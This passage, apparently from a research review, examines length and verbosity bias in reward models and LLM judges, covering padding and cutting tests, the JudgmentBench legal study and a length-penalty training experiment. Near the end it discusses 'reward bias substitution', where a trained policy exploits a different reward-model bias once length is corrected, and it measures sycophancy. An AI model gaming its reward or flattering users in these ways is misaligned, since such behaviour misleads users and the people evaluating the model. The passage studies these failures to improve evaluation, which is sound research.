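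One direction in a model's activations doesn't always capture everything the model represents about length. In a separate check, a simple classifier could use the Allen AI model's activations to tell verbose solutions from concise ones almost perfectly. After one direction was removed, the classifier did little better than guessing on that model, but still did much better than guessing on Skywork's smallest model.

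The probe also depends on the examples used to build it. For open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. They did not control for differences in content, so this probe may remove some of the reward for useful information as well as the effect of length.

### What rewriting changes besides length

Language models rarely change only the property they were asked to change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the purpose of the rewrite. When they reversed the sentiment of answers and then switched it back, the rewards didn't return to their original distribution, so the rewriting itself had affected the scores.

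Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For a short answer $y$, an evaluator would compare the lengthened version with a version that has been lengthened and then shortened again:

$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{long}(y)\big) - r\big(x, \text{short}(\text{long}(y))\big)$$

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so side effects such as typo corrections should cancel out, provided they are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typo corrections but doubtful when the rewriter changes length, because lengthening an answer tends to add statements and shortening it tends to delete them.

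Neither RM-Bench nor the GSM8K experiment has this safeguard. In RM-Bench, the formatted answers are originals, the plain ones have been rewritten once and the concise ones twice. In the GSM8K experiment, only the verbose solutions are rewrites. Some of the Allen AI model's 25-point drop could therefore reflect clumsy explanations or new mistakes in the rewrites, especially as a small model wrote them. Fein and colleagues describe checking the answers in the original solutions, but not in the rewrites.

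Rewriting can also make an error more obvious. One RM-Bench coding problem requires a function that rounds halves away from zero. The concise wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which doesn't do this. The detailed wrong answers add the false claim that it does. A reward model that scores the detailed versions lower may do so because of the false claim rather than the length.

Both tests also define quality as correctness, or as appropriate refusal on the safety prompts. They can detect when a reward model wrongly scores a long false answer above a short true one, but they don't measure how much a useful explanation should add to a true answer's score. For example, both ibuprofen answers are correct, so a reward model could pass every comparison in RM-Bench and still add too little or too much reward for the kidney warning.

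## LLM judges tested with padded and shortened answers

Editing an answer tests more directly whether a scorer gives the right credit for extra text. Padding the answer without adding information shouldn't raise its score, and cutting something the reader needs should lower it. For example, an experimenter could add a sentence to the ibuprofen answer repeating that the reader should ask a pharmacist, or remove its warning about the kidneys. Unlike the crossed tests of reward models, these tests don't need a wrong answer. The experimenter usually shows an LLM judge the original and the edited version and asks which is better.

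Neither edit is enough alone. A judge that always picks the shorter answer passes every padding test, and a judge that always picks the longer one passes every cutting test. Together, the tests have four possible results:

| | Prefers the complete answer to the cut one | Doesn't prefer the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't favour padding | Responds to content | Prefers short answers, or can't tell the versions apart |
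| Favours padding | Rewards length, and may or may not also recognise content | Likes filler and overlooks missing content |

The bottom-left result is ambiguous because it could come from a judge that scores only length or from one that scores content but also favours long answers. To distinguish between them, the experimenter can replace needed content with filler of the same length. A judge that scores only length should then show no preference for the complete answer.

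### Five judges from 2024 and 2025

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran both tests on five judges. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and creative writing, and then expanded them without, in principle, adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The judge could pick either answer or call a tie, and a tie was the expected verdict. The bias score is

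$$b = P(\text{picks the longer answer}) - P(\text{picks the shorter answer})$$

A judge that picks the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 10 times, with 10 ties, scores (30 − 10)/50 = +0.40.

For the cutting test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and kept roughly the first 40% of each, stopping at the end of a sentence. Here the judge should prefer the complete answer.

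| Judge | Release | Padding score | Picked the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | −0.12 | 100% |

Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so they are weak evidence about the judges of late 2026. Soumik specified a dated version only for Claude (14 May 2025). The names used for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models referred to whichever version the provider was serving on the day of each test.

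Llama and the Gemini models fall in the ambiguous bottom-left cell, but the length ratios help a little in interpreting their results. The longer answer was about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one in the padding test and 2.7 times as long in the cutting test. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the longer answer at most 70% of the time in the padding test (the maximum consistent with its score of +0.40) but 100% of the time in the cutting test, so it was probably responding to the missing content. For Llama, the figures are at most 72% and 88%, a difference that could be chance. The comparison is imperfect because the difference in word count was much larger in the cutting test (303 words against 114).

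Claude's preference for shorter answers is not well established. A score of −0.12 means that the shorter answer won six more of the 50 pairs than the longer one, and the 95% interval would include zero unless Claude had called about four fifths of the pairs ties. The cutting test is even smaller, so a perfect 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 87%. It is also easy, because an answer that stops 40% of the way through is usually recognisable as incomplete.

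A more serious problem is that in 16 of the 50 padding pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored the judges on whether they picked the longer answer. But the longer answer in those pairs is the original, and the shorter one may have lost content, so preferring the longer one could be correct. At the extreme, if Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the longer answer in all 16, its score on the other 34 pairs would be only +0.12. Under the same assumption, Llama's would be +0.18 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's −0.12. The verdicts on individual pairs are public, so anyone can recompute the scores without the 16 reversed pairs. Until somebody does, the positive scores are only moderate evidence that these judges reward padding.

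An earlier version of the analysis measured which position the judges preferred instead of which length. One of the paper's summary lists still describes all five judges as preferring concise answers, but the corrected scores contradict this.

### A length effect of almost zero in 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a very different conclusion. They tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with human votes. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge.

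The choice of judges can't explain the gap, because both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which has fixed, downloadable weights. It scored +0.44 in one study and 0.0011 in the other. The studies used different prompts and hosting services, but these differences would need an enormous effect to produce that gap.

The metrics' different scales explain only a small part of the gap. If Llama had favoured the longer answer as strongly in Norman and colleagues' pairs as in Soumik's, and the length differences were normally distributed around zero, the correlation would be about 0.44 × 0.80 = 0.35.

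A better explanation is the pairs Norman and colleagues used, which were unedited answers from different models. When one answer is clearly better, a judge's preference for length rarely changes the verdict. The correlation also depends on how length relates to quality in the pairs, so a judge biased toward longer answers could show no correlation if those answers tend to be worse.

Even so, the results are suspiciously close to zero. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so their errors aren't independent, but some of the correlations should still have been further from zero. A calculation error could explain this. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. If the analysis reversed the verdict for the second order but not the length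 difference, the two orders would cancel out for any judge that picked the same answer both times. This is only a guess, but Norman and colleagues plan to release the verdicts on individual pairs, which would settle it.

Norman and colleagues don't claim that verbosity bias has disappeared, and they warn that they used only one prompt. But they recommend giving the bias less prominence when validating judges. Their correlation is a weak basis for that advice, especially since some of the same judges did badly in a test where only the wrong answer was padded.

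### Padding only the wrong answer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, started with 2,092 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each has a correct answer and a wrong one with a single planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. GPT-4o then padded the wrong answer to about twice its length and left the correct one alone. (A second set, based on the JudgeBench benchmark, uses padding of about 1.5 times, but the paper's tables don't include its scores.)

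A judge passes a question if it picks the correct answer both before and after the padding. This pass rate also depends on how often the judge was right before the padding, so the table adds an estimated range for how often padding turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The upper limit is the share of verdicts that changed. The lower limit is the judge's pass rate on a separate test, in which GPT-4o polished the answers' style without lengthening them much, minus its pass rate on the padding test. This difference is a minimum because the judge must have been right about the original answers at least as often as it passed the style test.

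| Judge | Right before and after padding | Padding made a right verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 1% to 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 8% to 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 11% to 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 11% to 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 31% to 34% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 28% to 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.0% | 32% to 41% |

For the bottom three judges, doubling the length of a wrong answer made it win on more than a quarter of the questions. This error is much more harmful than preferring the longer of two equally good answers.

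GPT-4o's result is surprising because the model had seemed neutral in Soumik's test. But Soumik allowed ties, while Li and colleagues forced a choice and asked which answer was more "accurate, complete, and reliable". A padded answer can easily look more complete. The versions of GPT-4o may also have differed.

Like the GSM8K test of reward models, this test lengthens only one of the two answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have resisted padding because it detected the errors or because it favors shorter answers.

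The questions with a missing condition are roughly equivalent to the cutting test, and they nearly reverse the ranking from the padding test. The rank correlation between resistance to padding and accuracy on omissions was −0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the worst of the seven judges, picking the complete answer 86% of the time, compared with 95% for Llama and GPT-4o mini. Deleting a condition normally shortens an answer, so a judge that favours longer answers gets more of these questions right even if it doesn't detect the omission. This is tentative, because there were only seven judges and their scores spanned nine percentage points, but it is what we'd expect if the judges differ partly in how strongly they favour length.

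Small omissions can be far harder to spot than Soumik's large cuts. Li and colleagues also built 30 difficult omission questions, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the incomplete one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct answer only 37% of the time, and Llama, the best judge, picked it 57% of the time. These questions test several things, because the judge has to weigh the missing condition against the extra true statements.

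### Checking that padding adds nothing

All these results depend on the padding containing no new information, which is hard to guarantee. Fein and colleagues asked their rewriting model to "include additional context", which encourages it to add information. The JudgeBench prompt that Li and colleagues used is stricter, forbidding new facts but allowing "additional examples that restate existing points". But examples can still add information, because adding "such as lentils" to "eat foods rich in iron" tells some readers something they didn't know.

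Repeating sentences from the original avoids the problem completely. KC (2026) padded answers this way in *BabelJudge* and tested one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. It picked the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. Each figure covers 40 comparisons based on only 10 answers, so the difference between languages is uncertain. A judge that rejects obvious repetition might also still reward smooth, plausible filler, a limitation shared by Hu and colleagues' test of tripled answers.

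KC combines several measures into a reliability score, but its penalty for verbosity starts only when a judge picks the padded answer more than half the time, so a judge that picked answers padded with pointless repetition 49% of the time would not be penalized.

When the padding is more natural, people have to compare the padded answer with the original. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three annotators rated each of 250 padded answers on whether it kept the original's facts undistorted and whether it kept all the key points. These two checks work well for finding damage, but an answer could pass both and still contain a useful new fact. Annotators should also mark every claim in the longer version that the original neither states nor implies, and the experimenter should delete those claims or drop the pair.

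Software can first check whether the original answer entails each sentence of the padded one, meaning that the sentence must be true if the original is. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) uses a similar check to decide what text a language model can safely leave out, and notes that the models used for such checks rely heavily on word overlap. They might therefore accept "the minister overruled the court" as a restatement of "the court overruled the minister", so people still need to check a sample.

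Padding an answer shouldn't change its formatting. In Soumik's tests, four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose with the same content (scores of +0.40 to +0.76). If a rewriting model adds headings and lists while expanding an answer, a judge's preference for formatting will look like a preference for length.

Shortened answers also need checking, because the last 60% of a long answer may contain only optional detail, and a judge that then prefers the short version isn't making a mistake. Someone who knows the subject should mark the points a good answer requires before the experimenter cuts anything.

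### Two checks that need no new text

An evaluator who already has pairs with a known better answer can look for a length bias without editing anything. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses the difference between two accuracies:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy when the correct answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when it is shorter}$$

A judge that is right 85% of the time when the correct answer is longer and 65% of the time when it is shorter has an accuracy gap of 20 points. Zhao and colleagues' standard Qwen reward model had a gap of 24 points, which FiMi-RM reduced to 8.

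As on RM-Bench, the gap can shrink just because a judge becomes more accurate, so an evaluator comparing judges of different ability should also report the length preference in log odds. Accuracies of 99% and 97% give a gap of only 2 points, while 85% and 65% give a gap of 20, but the length preference in log odds is 0.56 for both pairs.

The check also works only if the two groups of pairs are equally difficult. If the longer correct answers tend to be much better than their rivals, and the shorter ones only slightly better, even an unbiased judge will have a positive gap. If the people who labelled the pairs were swayed by length, a judge with the same bias will agree with them and look more accurate than it is, so labels based on objective correctness are safer.

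An evaluator can instead take pairs that people rated as ties and count how often the judge picks the longer answer. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this for models that judge spoken answers and found that every model tested picked the longer one significantly more often. Answers rated as tied may still differ in content, but this check would be easy to run on the MT-Bench pairs that Norman and colleagues used.

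The other check is to split the comparisons into quartiles by length and compute the judge's accuracy in each. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* with four judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) on six datasets of long texts, which average about 9,250 tokens.

| Dataset | Accuracy from shortest to longest quartile |
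|---|---|
| Research reports, original documents | Mostly falls |
| Scientific surveys | Mostly falls |
| Checking final answers to reasoning problems | Mostly falls |
| Research reports, plain text | Peaks in the second quartile |
| Creative writing | No decline, and a rise for some judges |
| Medical reviews | No clear pattern |

The trend differs even between the two sets of research reports, so "judges get worse with length" would be wrong for half of the datasets. Some of the differences may be noise. The medical dataset has 180 comparisons, or 45 per quartile, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about 15 points. Sorting within each dataset was sensible, because the typical scientific survey is over 16 times as long as the typical piece of creative writing, and pooling the datasets would mostly have compared one with the other.

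Length quartiles show whether a judge becomes less reliable as texts get longer, but not whether it favours the longer answer in a pair. Pairs are sorted by the average length of their two answers, so a judge could prefer the longer one equally often in all four quartiles. Computing the accuracy gap within each quartile would reveal this preference, if there are enough pairs.

The same paper describes a failure that neither padding with restatements nor these checks would isolate. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The 12,000-token answer gave a lot of background information but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A thorough padding test would therefore include some pairs in which the extra text is true and on topic but useless to the person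 asking.

### Telling the judge to ignore length

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge in its prompt to penalise unnecessary length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends either this or truncating the answers to a fixed length before judging. Truncation is a poor idea when the end of an answer matters. For example, it could remove the kidney warning before the judge sees it.

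There is little direct evidence on whether telling a judge to ignore length works. Norman and colleagues and Li and colleagues each used one judging prompt throughout, and none of the strategies that Soumik compared includes that instruction. Soumik's results show, however, that a more careful prompt can shift judges toward padded answers. When the prompt required step-by-step analysis, GPT-4o's padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding a rubric and judging each pair in both orders raised the scores slightly further, to +0.28 and +0.14. The rubric's criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged the judges to reward elaboration.

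That combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. An evaluator who chose a prompt by its agreement with human votes could therefore end up with a judge more biased toward padding. The human voters may have partly shared the preference for thorough-looking answers, or the prompt may have improved other parts of the judgment enough to outweigh the bias.

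Telling a judge to disregard length also does not correct its bias toward answers that look informative. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, GPT-4o was 59 points more accurate when the correct answer was the more informative one than when it was the less informative one. Making the answers equally long reduced this gap only to about 45 points, and an instruction to disregard length is unlikely to do better.

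An evaluator who wants to use such an instruction should run the padding and cutting tests with and without it. A drop in the padding score to about zero is an improvement only if the judge still picks the complete answers, even when the cut version omits just one important condition. Otherwise, the instruction may have made the judge favor short answers.

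## JudgmentBench: when the better answer was usually longer

Padding tests add words that carry no value, but in much professional writing the extra words make one answer better than another. *JudgmentBench*, a set of legal tasks from researchers at Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal software company Harvey, is an extreme case. The researchers produced answers at known levels of quality and asked lawyers to compare them. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the better answer was also the longer one.

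### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

The 30 tasks come from Harvey's private BigLaw Bench and resemble the work of associates at large law firms. One task is to write an email telling a client what it may not do between signing a merger agreement and closing the deal. Another is to write questions for a first interview with a defendant.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt included a profile with six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The researchers set all six to the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") and generated 50 answers per task at each level. The "better" answer in a pair is the one from the higher level. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience had reviewed several ways of creating quality differences and found this one realistic.

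The prompt was the same at every level apart from the profile. It included an instruction to write concise answers without filler, and no instruction to write more at the higher levels. But completeness and analytical depth both take words, so it isn't surprising that the excellent answers were longer.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years in practice, judged the answers. On some tasks they compared the three answers in pairs, with no ties allowed. On others they scored each answer against a rubric that Harvey's legal experts had written. In 1,530 pairwise judgments, they picked the better answer 66.9% of the time (95% interval 62.2% to 71.5%).

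Combining the votes on each task with a Bradley-Terry model gave an order of the three levels that nearly always matched the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. This looks much stronger than 66.9% because pooling many votes amplifies any shared preference. It adds no evidence that the lawyers were responding to content, since lawyers who favoured longer answers two thirds of the time just for their length would have produced about the same correlation.

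### Why a regression can't separate the two

Suppose we try to separate length from quality with a logistic regression like those of AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. Let $q$ be +1 if answer A is the better one and −1 if answer B is, and let $\ell$ be +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. The model is

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \alpha q + \lambda \ell$$

where $\alpha$ is the pull of quality and $\lambda$ the pull of length. In 99.3% of the comparisons $q$ and $\ell$ are equal, so the right-hand side is just $(\alpha + \lambda)q$. A 66.9% chance of picking the better answer corresponds to log odds of 0.70, so the votes tell us that $\alpha + \lambda$ is about 0.70 and almost nothing else. Lawyers who care only about quality would fit ($\alpha = 0.70$, $\lambda = 0$), and so would lawyers who care only about length ($\alpha = 0$, $\lambda = 0.70$). Lawyers who dislike long answers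 but are very good at spotting quality would fit too ($\alpha = 1.2$, $\lambda = -0.5$).

Only the other 0.7% of comparisons, about 11 of them, can distinguish these explanations. We'd expect the better answer to win about seven of the 11 if only quality mattered, and about four if only length mattered. The correlation between $q$ and $\ell$ is 0.986, which makes the standard error of each coefficient about six times as large as it would be if $q$ and $\ell$ were uncorrelated. The 1,530 judgments therefore provide as much information about $\lambda$ as 43 would in a balanced design.

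Using exact word counts would let the regression compare pairs with large and small length gaps, but it still wouldn't separate length from quality, because a larger gap probably also means a larger difference in content. The researchers fit a model that predicted preferences from word count and other surface features, such as sentence length and the number of headings. It scored 0.67 for the lawyers' choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. We'd expect that result whether the lawyers were choosing by length or reading carefully.

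Collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no easier to interpret. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges grading medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, with a narrow interval of 1.20 to 1.43. The study compared answers to the same question graded by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer. Even so, a model's longer answers may contain more medical information, more padding, or both.

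### Small gaps, slow judgments and senior lawyers

The researchers divided the comparisons into quarters by word-count gap. In the quarter with the smallest gaps, which ran from 3 to 337 words, the lawyers picked the better answer 64.0% of the time. That implies an average of about 68% in the other three quarters. If we treat the judgments as independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 9 points, so there may be no difference.

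This is evidence against a preference that grows steadily with each extra word, because such a preference should have nearly disappeared where the length gaps were smallest. Length could still explain the result. A gap of 300 words is easy to see, and the effect of length on reward models and LLM judges seems to level off, so it may level off for lawyers too.

Lawyers picked the better answer 64.9% of the time when they took less than the median time and 70.8% when they took longer. If they had used length as a shortcut, we'd expect them to choose the longer answer, which was usually the better one, more often when they hurried. This is only weak evidence that they read carefully, since the slower judgments may have come from different people or different tasks.

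Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience picked the better answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Perhaps senior lawyers see less value in the extra detail, in which case "excellent" is partly a matter of taste. They may also have read less closely, and there were only seven of them.

### Rubrics and LLM judges on the same answers

Rubric scores were much worse than direct comparisons at recovering the intended order. The table shows how often the better answer won a direct comparison and how often it got the higher rubric score, with ties counting as half.

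| Who judged | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Always picking the longer answer | 99.3% | – |

A program that counts words would beat every judge in the table, and would also pass Soumik's cutting test. The middle column therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers.

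The prompt for these comparisons didn't mention length. In an earlier check of the quality levels, the researchers told GPT-5.4 not to reward verbosity by itself, and it picked the better answer in 136 of 200 pairs (68%). The instruction evidently didn't make it favour short answers, but the two prompts also differed in other ways, so we can't isolate the instruction's effect.

The scoring rules explain the rubric results for GPT-5.4 fairly clearly. The rubrics award points for things an answer should contain and deduct points for every instance of a fault, such as an invented fact or irrelevant material.

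| Level | Points awarded | Points deducted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.4 gave the excellent answers 0.9 more points than the intermediate ones but deducted 1.1 more, so they ended up slightly behind. Without its deductions, the excellent answers averaged a higher score than the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Deducting points for every fault can indirectly penalise length, because a longer answer offers more places to find one. The deductions were deserved if the faults were real, but removing the lawyers' own deductions raised the equivalent figure only from 57% to 63%, which suggests that GPT-5.4 was penalising things that the lawyers mostly did not.

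The lawyers' scores leave it unclear whether the longer answers contained more of what the tasks required. When the researchers compared excellent and intermediate answers on the same rubric item, the two got equal points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of 84 rubric items, 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. So the rubrics largely measured completeness, yet they showed little difference between answers that the model had written to be more complete and less complete.

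The researchers suggest that rubrics miss qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but can't easily list in advance, such as persuasive force. That is plausible, but it is also possible that much of the extra text was of little use and the lawyers liked it anyway. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, and that rubrics should work best when answers differ in which issues they cover, as real answers do.

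### Reversing the length order

To separate the effect of length from that of quality, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 judgments on pairs they had already seen. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but the model regenerated the weaker answer to be the longer of the two. The lawyers picked the better answer less often than they had before.

The paper splits the result into a part $L$ that belongs to length and a remainder $Q$. If we measure each win rate as its distance from 50%, then

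$$W_{\text{before}} - 50 = Q + L, \qquad W_{\text{after}} - 50 = Q - L$$

because length helped the better answer before the reversal and hurts it afterwards. Half the sum of the two results gives $Q$, and half the difference gives $L$. Here are three invented outcomes, in percentage points:

| Before | After | $Q$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 20 | 0 |
| 70% | 54% | 12 | 8 |
| 70% | 30% | 0 | 20 |

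The lawyers ignore length in the first row and judge only by length in the last. In the middle row, the remainder is still larger than the length part, even though the better answer barely wins after the reversal.

With 300 independent judgments before and after, $Q$ and $L$ would each have a margin of error of about 4 points. The real margins depend on how much the 12 lawyers differed and how similar each lawyer's two votes on a pair were.

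The calculation assumes that the reversal changes the sign of $L$ and leaves everything else alone. There are at least two ways for this to fail, and both can produce the middle row of the table:

- The longer version of the weaker answer may be a better answer. Suppose $Q$ is really 15 and $L$ is 5, but the new version includes extra content worth 6 points. The better answer's lead is then 15 − 6 − 5 = 4 points, or a win rate of 54%, and the calculation overstates $L$ as 8.
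- The new length gap may be smaller than the old one. Suppose $Q$ and $L$ are both really 10, but the weaker answer is only slightly longer after the reversal, so its length earns it just 6 points. The lead is again 10 − 6 = 4 points, and this time the calculation understates $L$.

Some lawyers may also have remembered choosing the unchanged excellent answer and chosen it again to be consistent, which would make $L$ look smaller than it is.

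The researchers warn that the decomposition doesn't separate length bias from substantive quality, since shortening a good answer can remove some of its content. Their experiment instead lengthened weak answers, which can add content. $L$ is therefore best read as the effect of the whole rewrite, including any substance added with the extra words.

The paper reports no LLM-judge results on the reversed pairs, where the longer answer is the weaker one. Running the judges on these pairs would take little compute and would show whether Claude Opus 4.8's 89% holds there.

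### What a shorter version would leave out

Suppose the merger agreement in the email task restricts the client in 14 ways before closing. One email explains all 14, including the exceptions, in 900 words, while another explains six in 400 words. A client who relies on the shorter email could take on a loan or dismiss an executive without knowing that the agreement forbids it.

"The better answer at equal length" has no single meaning here, because each way of equalizing the lengths changes the question. Cutting the first email to 400 words means dropping restrictions or exceptions that made it better. Padding the second to 900 words makes it worse to read without changing its content. Asking the model for a new 900-word version of the second would probably bring in some of the missing restrictions.

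If an evaluator instead used regression to subtract the whole association between length and preference, the excellent and intermediate answers would score about the same, and a developer might conclude that the extra completeness was worthless. Hu and colleagues' information mass measure wouldn't solve this either, because it doesn't distinguish a restriction the client must obey from background the client could skip.

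However, the 99.3% figure partly reflects the design. All six qualities rose together, so the better answer was always more complete. The researchers later generated answers with mixed profiles, high on some qualities and low on others, and GPT-5.4 picked the answer with the higher average 58% of the time. Mixed profiles could also help separate length from quality. If completeness and depth stayed fixed while precision and judgment varied, the better answers might not be longer than the others, and a preference for them would be much easier to interpret.

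Lawyers could also mark the sentences in each long answer that they would delete before sending it to a client. If they would delete a third of an excellent answer, that third is padding by their own standard. The evaluator could then compare the trimmed version with the original to see how many votes the padding added.

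## A length penalty that shortened answers and lowered accuracy

Most of the tests so far score answers written or collected in advance. A policy trained on a corrected reward writes new answers, which may have faults the test answers lacked. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a length penalty to see what else would change. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions.

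The starting model was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of varied instructions. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty for length:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{\ell(y)}{100}$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, which they set to 0, 4 or 8. At a strength of 8, shortening an answer from 200 tokens to 150 reduces the penalty by 4 points. They trained four policies at each strength, each with a different random seed. Brackets show 95% intervals.

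| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
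| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which the model only has to give a letter. TriviaQA asks open-ended factual questions, and the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The last row shows no clear trend in sycophancy, measured as the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones after the user questioned them.

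AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model gives three correct answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer has higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is useless for spotting errors.

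The AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Adding 0.04 to every confidence wouldn't have changed it, because the order would have stayed the same, so the model's confidence became less informative as well as higher. The model also became more overconfident. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4.

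### What the runs without a penalty show

All the runs used the same starting model, reward model, prompts and number of steps. Without a penalty, the trained policies matched the starting model on TriviaQA accuracy, confidence and AUROC, so training on this reward model didn't by itself cause the decline. Comparing the penalised policies only with the starting model would not have ruled out that cause.

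It is less clear how the penalty lowered accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, while reward models tend to score confident answers higher. That is plausible, since Fein and colleagues found both overconfidence and length biases in recent reward models. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward for confidence caused the change. They suggest testing this by measuring how reward scores vary with stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, with length held fixed. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was so strong that shorter answers earned more reward even when they were worse.

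With a penalty of 4, answers averaged 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, and accuracy and confidence changed too little to show a clear effect. A penalty of 8 did clear damage, and it made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence against making answers shorter than they originally were than against keeping them from growing.

The size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain. With 1,000 TriviaQA questions, sampling error alone would give each run a margin of about 3 points. The interval for the strongest penalty is much wider, from 29% to 52%, which implies that the four runs typically differed by more than 10 points. One or two of them may have lost a lot of accuracy while the others barely changed.

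### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

A developer could check a length correction by scoring a fixed set of answers and confirming that the reward no longer rises with length. The correction could pass this check even if the policy later learned to exploit a different bias, because the test set doesn't contain the answers the policy will write. Lamparth and colleagues call this failure reward bias substitution. The same difference between the test and the optimisation explains their earlier result, in which a calibration curve removed the pooled length correlation but made some reward models' picks worse.

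They also prove that no statistic computed from a fixed test set can always detect the problem. For a given reward model, correction, true reward and test set, there are four starting models that have identical test-set statistics but lead to four different outcomes after training.

The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which could stand for length, confidence and quality. The learned reward is the sum of all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length from the learned reward. The three are uncorrelated in the test set, but length can be correlated with the other two in a starting model's answers. When training rewards length, it also shifts whatever is correlated with length. With each feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages by

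$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

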